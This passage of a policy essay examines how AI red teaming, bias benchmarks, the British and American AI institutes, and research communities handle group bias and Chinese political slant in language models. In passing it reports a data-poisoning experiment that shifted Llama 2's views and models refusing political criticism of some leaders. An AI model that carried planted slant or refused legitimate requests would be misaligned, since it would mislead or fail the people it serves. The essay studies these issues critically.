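Feffer and colleagues examined six public red-teaming exercises, including the first DEF CON contest and tests of GPT-4 and Bing Chat. The organisers differed on what the exercise was for, who should take part and what to publish. Only three of the six led to the publication of specific examples of harmful behaviour. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since rescinded, defined red teaming as a search for flaws that included "harmful or discriminatory outputs", but the definition did not specify who should search or what should happen to the results. Feffer and colleagues conclude that offering red teaming as the answer to every risk "verges on security theater".

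They propose a list of questions for organisers. Before a test, a team should say which weakness it is looking for, why it chose that one, and how much risk is acceptable. Afterwards, it should say who will fix the problem and how they will check the fix. To define acceptable risk for Systems A and B, a team would have to decide in advance whether it cared about the average or the worst-off group.

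Gillespie and colleagues, who work at Microsoft but didn't use inside information, are more concerned with who does the testing. They compare red teaming with the early days of social media, when companies relied on their own engineers to recognise harmful posts and often underestimated the harm to women and minorities. Employees who test models may have little training in languages, culture, history or ethics. More than 50 outside experts helped test GPT-4, but they came mainly from cybersecurity and from trust and safety, the work of policing online platforms.

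Their essay relies on this comparison and doesn't measure which harms AI red teams miss. But Singapore's challenge supports the point about expertise, because most engineers would have missed the Thai idiom. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) recommends involving the public in red teaming so that communities' own concerns guide it. Gillespie and colleagues warn, however, that asking marginalised people to explain their own marginalisation can easily become a transaction that mostly benefits the company.

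Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft accept much of this criticism. They acknowledge a "healthy dose of skepticism" about red teaming and want people from different cultures to help design the tests. Their team was already working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on how to test chatbots that talk to people in distress. However, they don't think a red team should be expected to produce scores, and other teams at Microsoft run the benchmarks. A benchmark measures harms that are already defined, while a red team can find new ones.

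This is a good answer to the complaint that red teaming doesn't measure anything, provided the company has those other teams. It does less to answer the complaint about what happens afterwards, because the red team only identifies risks and leaves the repairs to the product teams. Only one of the five case studies that Bullwinkel and colleagues published describes a repair. Engineers updated an outdated video component with a familiar security hole and cut it off from the network. That kind of repair wouldn't remove the bias in the case of the secretaries and bosses.

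### Bias benchmarks and general ability

A benchmark gives every model the same questions and scores the answers the same way, which avoids some of the problems with contests. In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues had 23 models write more than 650,000 stories in ten languages and analysed which traits the models gave to which groups. They found over 1,500 statistically significant stereotypes, and 247 people helped to judge which were harmful. Each model wrote thousands of stories, so one unlucky choice of names hardly affects the results. The researchers also found that language models have systematic blind spots when they judge harm, which is a problem for automated scoring.

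One problem with benchmarks is that test conditions may not match real use. *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (2024) warns that small changes in testing procedure can alter results, and that users may change a model's settings after the developer has tested it. Long conversations are also hard to recreate in a test. For a similar reason, simple hiring tests missed the bias that Karvonen and Marks found.

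A good score may also reflect general ability. Suppose a benchmark describes a theft without identifying the thief, asks who did it, and counts a guess based on a stereotype as biased. A model with better reading comprehension can tell that the thief isn't identified, so it will score better even if its developer has done nothing about bias.

*Safetywashing* (2024) tested for this problem by comparing dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general abilities. Many of the safety scores rose closely with ability and with the computing power used in training, so a company could present an ordinary improvement in its models as progress on safety. The finding doesn't apply to every benchmark, so researchers have to check each bias test separately. The relationship isn't always simple, since some newer models in Gao and colleagues' hiring study had the opposite bias to the oldest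 one.

*Safetywashing* proposes limiting AI safety research to goals separable from general improvements in ability. That would make it harder for companies to take credit for safety work they haven't done, but it could also exclude work that makes systems fairer. For example, a developer might halve a speech recogniser's errors on accented speech, a problem Amodei and colleagues raised, just by training a better model. The system would be fairer to those speakers, but the work might not count as safety research.

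## What the British and American institutes dropped and added

Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute in the first week of November 2023. Leading companies later agreed to let both institutes test their most capable models before release, so the institutes see new systems before university researchers and most regulators. Both have since dropped "Safety" from their names, and neither now lists unfair treatment of groups among the problems it works on.

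### Bias in the original British remit

When the British institute launched, the government said it would examine risks ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI altogether. A longer paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, described four kinds of test, covering abilities that criminals or hostile states could misuse, effects on society, the safety and security of AI systems themselves, and loss of control. Biased outputs and systemic discrimination came under effects on society, along with manipulation and privacy.

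The institute did some of this work. In February 2024 it published a case study which found that a language model's career advice depended on a person's sex and social class. The study compared groups, much as the paired-resume audits of hiring models do.

The British institute's main assessments concentrated on risks other than bias. The first results, in May 2024, covered chemistry and biology, hacking, agents, and how easily users could get past a model's safeguards. In November and December the British and American institutes published joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. These dealt mainly with biology, hacking and software development. A company that submitted a model in 2024 would probably have learned nothing about whether it favoured some job applicants over others.

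### What Peter Kyle moved and what he kept

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, lists chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse among the risks the institute would work on. It also introduces a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, and states that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

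Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained the decision in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that his department was already dealing with bias in other ways. These included the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports projects to reduce bias and discrimination, and work on AI assurance, meaning checks on whether systems are safe and responsible to use.

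Kyle kept loss of control in the institute's remit and left bias to the rest of his department, so he did not draw the line at the presence of an attacker. A model can escape its developer's control without one, just as a hiring model can learn bias from prejudiced managers. Most of the examples in his letter involve an attacker, but near the end he warns that risks may also come "from the models themselves".

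Severity explains part of this choice, since losing control of a very capable model could be catastrophic. It doesn't explain why Kyle kept fraud, which usually harms one person at a time, as an unfair rejection does. He seems to have kept problems that either involve a criminal or could threaten the whole country, and everyday bias does neither. Bias that a contractor deliberately planted in an employer's training data might still qualify as a crime, but Kyle doesn't discuss this in the letter.

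### How much the British work changed

In the press release, Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change". Ian Hogarth, its chair, said it had focused on security from the start. The assessments published in 2024 and the research agenda that the institute released in May 2025 mostly support them. The agenda covers cyber misuse, chemistry and biology, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, safeguards and alignment, and most of these subjects continue earlier work.

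The institute gave up bias and freedom of speech as subjects but kept some research on society. Its 2025 agenda includes "human influence", which covers manipulation and people's emotional reliance on AI. That year its researchers and academic colleagues published an experiment on how AI changes people's political opinions, in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 language models. The methods that made the models most persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

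The agenda has no equivalent of the career-advice study. That study was a small part of the institute's output, so Kyle's claim is close to the truth about most of its staff's daily work, but less accurate about what they were allowed to do. A researcher who wanted to test every new model for hiring bias could have cited the institute's founding paper in support in 2024, but a year later she would have had to argue against a letter from the minister.

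Some of the institute's more recent tests of new models are very narrow. In July, the institute and its American counterpart assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model got to step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, on average, while the most capable American models got to step 28.5. The assessment covers only hacking and the safeguards against it, possibly in part because the way the model was hosted limited what the testers could run.

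### Who deals with bias in Britain

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British organisation that studies how AI affects society, said he was "deeply concerned" that the government had cut bias out of the AI Security Institute's scope. He doubted that the government still had a plan to deal with harms from bias elsewhere.

The Fairness Innovation Challenge, a competition launched in 2023, gives some support to that doubt. It offered up to £400,000 in total, whereas the taskforce that became the institute started with £100 million. A competition of that size can improve a few tools, but it can't test every important model before release.

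There is still a good case for a narrow institute. Testing whether a model can help someone make a chemical weapon takes rare expertise and sometimes secret information, whereas a university team can measure hiring bias with ordinary prompts. An institute that tried to cover every harm could do the specialised work badly, and one that ruled on political speech might lose the trust of much of the country.

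Other British bodies have power over discrimination, which the Equality Act prohibits. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, published audits of AI recruitment tools in November 2024. It found tools that let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and others that guessed candidates' gender and ethnicity, often from their names. The audits produced almost 300 recommendations.

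This answer is strong for recruitment tools but weaker for the general-purpose models they are built on. The Information Commissioner typically examines a company that sells or uses a hiring product, while the institute can examine the underlying model before anyone builds a product on it. Once the institute has access to the model, adding a paired-name test would cost very little. No other public body seems to have received the same access when bias was removed from the institute's remit.

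### "AI fairness" leaves the American agreement

In the United States, the change began with a research agreement. The American institute, part of NIST, worked with a consortium of companies, universities and other organisations. In March 2025, *WIRED* reported that NIST had sent its members a revised agreement. Smith (2025), who discusses the report, writes that NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members and asked them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". In the earlier agreement, NIST had encouraged members to identify bias and discrimination in models' outputs.

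The trade publication Biometric Update described a much stronger instruction, which required scientists to remove all references to the three terms from their objectives. Smith's description implies that members could still study fairness, although NIST no longer asked them to. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* notes that NIST has not published records of the consortium's meetings or accomplishments, so outsiders can't tell how much research on discrimination was under way before the change or how much of it stopped.

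Smith objects that AI bias is a scientific matter, not an ideological one. She is right that researchers can measure it, as the paired-resume audits show. Deciding how large a gap to tolerate is partly a political judgement, but so is deciding how much ideological bias to tolerate. Ideological bias is also harder to measure, because researchers can make two resumes identical except for the name but have no equally simple way to construct a neutral answer about abortion or immigration.

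In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. NIST (2025) describes CAISI as the industry's main contact in government for testing and for research on "harnessing and securing" commercial AI. NIST calls the change a reform of the existing institute, which would stay within NIST.

### The order on "woke AI"

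In July 2025 President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It sets two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" means that a model should give accurate answers and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers should not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them.

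The order's main example of ideology is diversity, equity and inclusion. It cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as popes and Vikings. Google had paused Gemini's generation of images of people in 2024 over similar errors. The company explained that it had tuned the model to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong. An attempt to correct one kind of group bias had produced false images, and the order treats such results as ideological bias.

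Both descriptions are reasonable in that case, but they fit the hiring model less well. If equally qualified applicants from group B get fewer callbacks, closing the gap makes the model's judgements more accurate. But when somebody asks for a picture of "a boss", there is no correct sex to draw. Microsoft's red team faced the same difficulty when it tested images of bosses and secretaries.

The order does oppose discrimination by race or sex, but as part of what it describes as diversity, equity and inclusion. That description also includes "unconscious bias", as an ideological concept. A developer might therefore worry that a correction for prejudiced hiring data would look political to a federal customer, even if the correction only made the model treat equal candidates equally. The order lets developers address this concern by disclosing such choices in documents such as the model's specifications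 or its hidden instructions.

In December 2025, the White House's budget office issued guidance that requires agencies to ask sellers for documents such as a model card, which describes a model and its limits, and for a way to report answers that violate the two principles. The guidance sets no pass mark for neutrality, so two agencies could read the same documents and reach different conclusions.

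CAISI does not enforce the order, but NIST has announced an agreement for the centre to support AI evaluation during procurement for USAi, a government platform for AI tools. This could bring the centre closer to judging whether American models are neutral, although the announcement concerns evaluation in general.

### The consortium and the centre in 2026

In May 2026 NIST renamed the consortium the NIST AI Consortium and invited new members to join its six task groups. Only one, Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL), has "bias" in its name. It works with IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies. The group studies misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack to help intelligence analysts use language models with confidence.

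BENGAL's description doesn't mention unequal treatment of groups, though an analyst might well care about bias in a model that summarises foreign news. Another task group will develop tools for assessing AI's "risks and impacts", which could include fairness research but doesn't require it. NIST's general risk framework still has a task on fairness and bias. Group bias is therefore no longer in the specialised centre's mandate, but NIST as a whole has not abandoned it.

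After September's executive order on terminology, the centre changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) describes NASA's rush to make the same change, so the new name is probably weak evidence of the centre's own priorities.

According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's work on national security concentrates on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also assesses security vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence" from the use of adversaries' systems, including backdoors. The centre's list of tasks does not mention fairness or discrimination. Its mandate no longer includes group bias, but now includes, as a security matter, ideological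 bias that serves a foreign adversary.

### How CAISI scores agreement with the Communist Party

CAISI's work on ideological bias stems from the AI Action Plan of July 2025, in which the White House told the centre to study Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with Chinese Communist Party (CCP) talking points, and to publish the results where appropriate.

The first results came out on 30 September. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones across 19 benchmarks, most of which measured ability or security. One set of politically sensitive questions tested whether the models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's account of events. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading CCP narratives" as the American ones.

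*DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. In English, that is two or three more such answers per hundred sensitive questions, a smaller difference than the ratio suggests. CAISI ran the models on its own computers, so the slant came from the models, not from a filter on DeepSeek's website.

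In December 2025, CAISI published a similar test of Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot AI model. This time it used four languages and reported a "CCP alignment score", which it defines as the average percentage of party talking points that a model agrees with when it answers a question. As a formula, this is roughly:

score = average, over all questions, of (talking points the answer agrees with / talking points listed for that question)

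Suppose a question about a protest comes with four talking points, for example that foreign agents organised it and that the police showed restraint. An answer that agrees with one of the four scores 25%. The evaluators average these scores over all the questions, separately for each language.

Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and very low in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI found the Chinese-language result similar to that of DeepSeek R1-0528, which it called the most censored Chinese model it had tested.

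The Kimi scores can't be compared with the DeepSeek scores from September, because CAISI had added questions and talking points in the meantime. Kimi's 7% in English therefore doesn't show that it was more slanted than DeepSeek V3.1, which scored 5%. Kimi can be compared only with GPT-5, two versions of DeepSeek R1 and a model from Alibaba, which CAISI also ran through the expanded test.

#### What the score leaves out

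A model could average 26% by repeating every talking point on about a quarter of the questions and none on the rest, or by including about one talking point in four in every answer. Readers could learn to distrust the first kind of model on certain subjects, but they would find the second kind's slant much harder to notice.

CAISI also calls its results a measure of censorship, but the score counts agreement with talking points. A model that refuses to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square censors the subject completely, but it would presumably score zero because a bare refusal contains no talking points. If so, a developer could improve its model's score by making it refuse more often.

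Refusals matter more for some models than for others. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) describes tests by Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, using hundreds of political questions. DeepSeek's latest model often refused to answer, but other recent Chinese models rarely did and often endorsed official positions instead. Readers of the results can choose to count a refusal as neutral, count it as fully pro-China or leave it out, which they can't do with CAISI's single score.

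The two tests also differ in what they treat as slant. CAISI's first report covered inaccurate or misleading narratives. Ozerov's measure includes any answer that describes the Chinese government positively from a Western liberal-democratic perspective, or sides with government authority on a question of values. That is a fair way to measure political leaning, but a model could score as pro-China for saying something true.

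Context also changes the answers. In Ozerov's tests, telling a Chinese model that an American company was using it generally reduced its pro-China lean, as, typically, did running it inside software for coding agents. A score based on plain questions may therefore overstate the slant an American software company would see, though the slant might appear in other forms. During routine tasks, some models used official Chinese terms implying that Taiwan is part of China, as did OpenAI's most recent image model.

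### The 2026 assessments

CAISI published more assessments of Chinese models in 2026, but the reported results do not seem to include the talking-points test. In April, CAISI measured DeepSeek V4 Pro's capabilities and running cost, and it published the results in May. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) added tests of agent security and safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI's September assessment of that model concerned its ability to carry out cyber-attacks.

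| Model | Published | What CAISI reported on |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Abilities, adoption and party talking points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Abilities and cost |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Abilities, agent security and safeguards |
| Kimi K3, with the British institute | July 2026 | Cyber abilities and safeguards |
| GLM-5.3 | September 2026 | Cyber abilities |

CAISI may have run the test without publishing the results, since the Action Plan lets it decide whether to publish. Or it may have decided that hacking was more urgent, which would be understandable when freely available models can build working attacks. Either way, foreign influence remains in the centre's mandate, but a buyer who wants to know how a Chinese model from 2026 answers questions about Taiwan needs another source.

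CNAS (2026), an American national security think tank, wants much more of this testing. It proposes that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment of every advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release. It says the models' ideological alignment with the party is "deepening with every new model". Ozerov's results don't fit that claim well. DeepSeek R1, from January 2025, comes first in his ranking of pro-China lean, ahead of all the newer Chinese models. The two analyses used different methods, so his results don't refute the claim, but they are a good reason to keep publishing comparable scores.

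### Does foreign influence justify the difference?

The first argument for treating Chinese political slant as a security problem is that the slant is deliberate. China requires public chatbots to pass a test designed to reward it. The managers whose prejudice biased the hiring model did not plan to bias it, and nobody was trying to use it to influence a foreign country. CNAS lists Chinese models' alignment with the Communist Party among threats it calls "concrete", along with their usefulness in cyber-attacks.

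The slant can also be hard to see or remove. CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, asked Chinese models about human rights, opposition and minorities in other countries. Kimi switched to the party's messaging in about a third of its answers on sensitive topics, and DeepSeek did so in about a quarter, sometimes without mentioning the country in the question. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* reports that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the party's guidance. Ozerov found that some modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models leaned less towards China, but that the slant could reappear.

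These are good reasons for a government to run the test. They are weaker evidence of a threat to national security, because the studies measure what models write, not what readers come to believe. The British experiment with 77,000 people found that AI can persuade people politically, but its models were set up to persuade. A stray talking point in an answer about Thailand could have a much smaller effect, or none.

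CAISI also has an interest in the outcome. Its successor's mandate includes ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international standards, and Lutnick cited the DeepSeek results when he called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". But CAISI has also reported results that favour Chinese companies. It found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable OpenAI model on five of seven benchmarks, and that publicly known attacks never hijacked GLM-5.2. The political test deserves more suspicion than those benchmarks, because it is easier to check whether a program works than whether an answer is misleading.

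#### The same slant in American models

The mandate covers foreign influence only when it comes from adversaries' systems, but the party's narratives also reach American systems. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a study in *Nature* in which Waight and colleagues asked models the same political questions in Chinese and English. GPT-4o's Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions than its English answer 84% of the time, and Claude Opus's was 88.2% of the time. If language made no difference, both figures would be about 50%. The percentages don't measure how much more favourable the Chinese answers were.

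Waight and colleagues suspected the training data, and tested this on Llama 2, a Meta model trained on little or no Chinese state media. They trained it further on 6,400 news items that the Chinese state had scripted. Its answers were then friendlier to Beijing than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. After training on 64,000 items, it described China as democratic.

The researchers did not find that Beijing had deliberately manipulated the American companies' models. The slant may arise because state media produce much of the political writing available in Chinese. If so, the attacker test would class it as an accident in GPT-4o, even if the same sentence from DeepSeek counted as foreign influence. Ozerov also found that most models, including American ones, answered more favourably in Chinese, although the difference was much larger in Chinese models. That supports testing Chinese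 models first while still testing the others.

American models may also apply foreign restrictions on speech to people who don't live under them. Osmonbekov describes a test by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions. Testers in Australia asked ten models from American companies and DeepSeek for political criticism of leaders in ten countries. The models refused 34% of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of those about freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping and wrote all five about Donald Trump.

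Officials in either country could leave that problem alone, the British because their institute does not focus on freedom of speech and the Americans because Anthropic is not an adversary. Kyle did, however, tell his institute to test models wherever they come from, while the American rule on influence depends on the developer's country.

#### Adding one test and dropping another

Foreign influence could justify adding a political test, but it does not explain why group bias was dropped. CAISI ran 19 benchmarks on seven models, so also checking for a hiring gap would add little work.

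The better defence of the omission is that other bodies already enforce the law against discrimination. American employers and their suppliers do face lawsuits, including the one against Workday. But in April 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases of disparate impact, in which a practice unintentionally harms one group more than another. The hiring model that learned from old decisions is such a case. Applicants can still sue, but they would first have to discover the difference in how the model treats groups, which a public test could have revealed.

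CAISI's results on Kimi K2 Thinking also show a difference between groups of users. People who asked in Chinese got answers that agreed with 26% of the party's talking points, compared with 7% for people who asked in English. A fairness researcher would report this as a 19-percentage-point gap in how the model serves two groups of users, including Chinese speakers in the United States. For comparison, CAISI asked GPT-5 the same questions in the same four languages, so it can already look for such a gap in American models.

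## Conferences, co-authorship and research money

University researchers can study hiring bias whether or not a government institute does, but they still need collaborators, funding, and conferences that will publish their results. Two recent studies measure how much safety and ethics researchers share collaborators and conferences. Both count fairness as part of ethics.

### Who writes papers with whom

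Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers that twelve conferences published between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then had a language model remove papers that weren't mainly about either subject. This left 6,442 papers. Each paper got a score:

score = safety keywords / (safety keywords + ethics keywords)

A paper scores 1 if it is purely about safety and 0 if it is purely about ethics. An author's score combines the keywords from all their papers.

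They then built a network of the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers, linking any two who had written one together. Homophily is the tendency to associate with people like oneself, and here it is a simple fraction:

homophily = links between people in the same community / all links

The network's homophily was 83.1%. Two groups of equal size that mixed freely would have a homophily of about 50%, but connections in real networks are less even, so Roytburg and Miller used two null models, which are randomised versions of the real network, to estimate what chance alone would produce. One keeps every link and reassigns the safety and ethics labels at random. The other keeps each person's number of links but changes whom they connect to. The real network's homophily was well above what either model produced over 1,000 runs.

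#### How half the authors can be mixed

The 83.1% figure seems at first to conflict with the finding that 51% of these authors are mixed. Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaborations between people "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics", but only 49% of the authors fit that description.

Their other figures suggest what happened. They report that 73.5% of safety researchers' links are with other safety researchers, and that 68.2% of ethics researchers' links are with other ethics researchers. Suppose that everyone belongs to one of the two groups and that 100 links run between them. The percentages then imply about 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics:

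homophily = (277 + 214) / (277 + 214 + 100) = 83.1%

This matches the published figure, so the calculation seems to have no third group for mixed authors. Mixed authors can't have been left out either, because a network of only pure authors would have no links between the groups, and its homophily would be 100%. If a pure safety author and a pure ethics author wrote a paper together, its keywords would count towards both of their scores and make at least one of them mixed.

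The calculation probably assigned each mixed author to the side on which they had published more. Someone with nine safety papers and one on discrimination would count as a safety researcher. If so, the two findings are compatible. Many researchers sometimes publish on the other side, but they usually write with people who share their main interest.

The method also exaggerates the separation, because a shared paper pushes its authors toward the same label. Suppose every researcher has three papers, a coin toss decides whether each paper is about safety or ethics, and the majority decides the researcher's side. Two people who share one paper will be on the same side 62.5% of the time, even though nobody chose a colleague by field. Shuffling the labels removes this effect from the null model but not from the real network, so the comparison isn't quite fair. A better test would label each pair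 of co-authors using only papers they did not write together. Some of the separation would probably remain, since 83.1% is well above 62.5%, but the coin-toss example is too simple to show how much.

#### Bridges between the communities

Roytburg and Miller also studied who connects the two communities. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors linking safety researchers to ethics researchers they had never worked with. Of these chains, 58.0% pass through the best-connected 1% of authors, and 88.1% pass through the best-connected 5%. (The paper's abstract attributes more than 85% of the bridges to 5% of papers, but the detailed results are about authors.) Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between the fields depends on a few brokers and would be fragile without them.

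The null models make this much less striking. When the safety and ethics labels are shuffled at random among the same researchers, the best-connected 5% still carry 86.4% of the chains. These authors connect the network as a whole, and the actual boundary between safety and ethics adds less than two percentage points to their share. The network's fragility is also similar in both cases. After the 200 best-connected authors are removed, the top 5% of those remaining carry 50.8% of the chains with the real labels and 47.5% with random ones.

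The results for distance between researchers are also mixed. Only 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher are within five steps of each other, compared with an expected 21.5% if the labels were random. But the figure is 15.0% for pairs of ethics researchers and 23.6% for pairs of safety researchers, so by this measure ethics researchers are slightly closer to safety researchers than to each other. Perhaps this is because ethics draws on law, philosophy and social science, whose scholars often write alone or in small groups.

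There is decent evidence that safety and ethics researchers tend to work with others in their own field, but weak evidence that only a handful of people keep the two fields in contact. Co-authorship also doesn't capture other kinds of influence, such as when a fairness researcher borrows a method from a safety paper without meeting the person who wrote it.

### What safety and ethics researchers publish

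In *Whose Safety?*, Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro sorted 69,290 papers by topic, covering the same six years and ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and ethics. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to label it as safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning. A closer reading then removed papers in which safety or ethics was only a minor topic, leaving 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

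Safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%), while ethics papers grew from 318 to 1,213 (6.0%). Safety overtook ethics, but ethics papers still nearly quadrupled, which counts against the idea that safety has driven ethics out of the conferences. These figures can't show whether ethics would have grown faster without the competition.

The two fields also rely on different evidence:

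| Share of papers that use | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| A model's internal workings | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |
| Systems already in use | 0.8% | 4.8% |

Silva and Oduro criticise safety research for measuring models instead of studying the people whom models affect. The table supports them, but their criticism also applies to ethics research, since fewer than one in ten ethics papers used data from participants. A researcher can score a model on a benchmark in an afternoon, whereas interviewing blind job seekers takes months, and both fields reward people who publish often.

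Safety papers at these conferences also focus less on catastrophe than the field's public image suggests. Only 28 of the 2,182 papers (1.3%) were mainly about biological risks, dangerous capabilities, scheming and deception, or controlling models that might resist. Nearly three-quarters were about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red teaming, or alignment training. Some research on catastrophic risks may appear in workshops, preprints and company reports, which the sample excludes.

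#### What the labels decide in advance

Silva and Oduro gave each paper only one label, and they put social bias in language models under ethics unless a paper treated it mainly as a safety problem. These rules produced part of the separation between safety and ethics papers, and they are part of the reason that only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race and none names Black communities.

They acknowledge this problem and offer other measures to avoid it. One is how often safety papers deal with race, but this still depends on which papers count as safety. Their measure of where papers appear is better because it does not depend on that classification. Of the 254 papers that focused on race, 139 (55%) appeared at three ethics conferences that published only 2.5% of the whole sample.

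They also looked at the words researchers used. Only 3 of the 254 abstracts described racial harm in the language of safety. Several of the others were about tools that safety researchers build or use. These papers found, for example, that toxicity filters and alignment training can harm speakers of African American English, but they presented this as an ethics problem. This is good evidence of how researchers describe racial harm, but weaker evidence that safety researchers would reject such a paper, since "bias" is the ordinary word for the problem and few people would deliberately avoid it.

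Silva and Oduro go further, concluding that whether a harm counts as a catastrophe or as bias depends on who is harmed. They draw on the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who argues that Western thought treats one kind of person as if he represented all of humanity. Their data fit this conclusion but also fit a more mundane explanation, that most of these papers leave out Black people because they don't discuss people at all. Only 11.3% of safety abstracts, and 2% of interpretability abstracts, mention any harm to people or social groups. That is still a reason to worry about what the field will overlook, but it doesn't show that researchers weighed some people's suffering against others'.

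The two bibliometric studies both describe a gap between ethics and "safety", but they reinforce each other less than they might seem to because they mean quite different sets of papers by "safety". Silva and Oduro matched 4,317 papers that appear in both studies. They agreed with 81.1% of Roytburg and Miller's ethics labels, but with only 27.3% of their safety labels. Roytburg and Miller had counted general work on robustness as safety, while Silva and Oduro mostly put it under reliability.

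Security hardly appears as a separate field in either study, and much of what security researchers do is spread across the other labels. Silva and Oduro classify a method for training a model without exposing people's data as ethics, and an attack that extracts private data from a language model as safety. Their papers on privacy, red teaming and resistance to attack could all reasonably count as security research. Privacy accounts for 949 of their 4,226 ethics papers, and for almost half of the ethics papers at two of the largest machine-learning conferences. Red teaming and resistance to attack make up a quarter of their safety papers.

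### What the conferences invite

Neither study covers the main computer-security conferences. The closest is SaTML, the IEEE conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, which contributed 130 of the 102,329 papers in Roytburg and Miller's dataset. Security conferences' calls for papers better indicate whether a fairness researcher would be welcome, because they state what the organisers will consider.

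SaTML has invited fairness research since its first call, which listed fairness, accountability and transparency separately. UW ECE (2022), an engineering department at the University of Washington, posted that call on its advising blog. In the 2026 call, IEEE SaTML asks for work on the "security, privacy, and fairness" of learning systems and lists "Fairness and interpretability" as a topic. A researcher could submit a fairness audit of a hiring system there without having to frame it around an attacker.

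The 2027 USENIX Security call for papers has headings for the security and the privacy of machine learning, but none for fairness. In separate instructions, USENIX requires machine-learning papers to include a threat model that sets out who the attacker is, what they can attack, and how general and practical the attack would be. A paper on robustness must involve an adversary who "deliberately" affects the system's performance. Work on coping with noisy data or accidental patterns is out of scope, and the organisers reject out-of-scope papers without review.

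This is the attacker test with real consequences for somebody's career. A paper showing that a contractor could poison a hiring model's training data would qualify. A paper showing that prejudiced managers had produced the same 10-point gap would not, even if it affected far more applicants. FairTest, the tool that treated unfairness as a software bug, would probably fail too, since it assumes honest developers. (It appeared at a different security conference, so this doesn't show that the rules have become stricter.)

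USENIX's topics do include some social harms. They cover protecting people from harassment, abuse and disinformation, where it is usually easy to identify somebody who intends the harm. They also cover security and privacy "policy and/or ethics". The conference expects researchers to behave ethically whatever their subject. For 2026, it required every paper to have an appendix on who the research might affect and how. For 2027, the appendix is only "strongly encouraged". A researcher who attacks a hiring system may therefore have to consider the applicants when planning the experiment, even though unfairness to applicants is not a listed topic.

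The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy takes a similar approach. Its call for this year's event, *IEEE Security and Privacy Symposium 2026*, lists four machine-learning topics, which cover attacks, confidentiality, integrity and availability, and the verification of security and privacy properties. The nearest topic to fairness is "Security for at-risk populations", which would suit a study of whether safeguards protect speakers of some languages less than others, but not a study of who gets a job interview. The 2027 event keeps the general rule that a paper needs a clear application to security or privacy. One of the people running that event is Nicolas Papernot, whose 2016 survey listed fairness among the goals of defending machine learning, so a narrow call doesn't have to mean that the organisers consider fairness unimportant.

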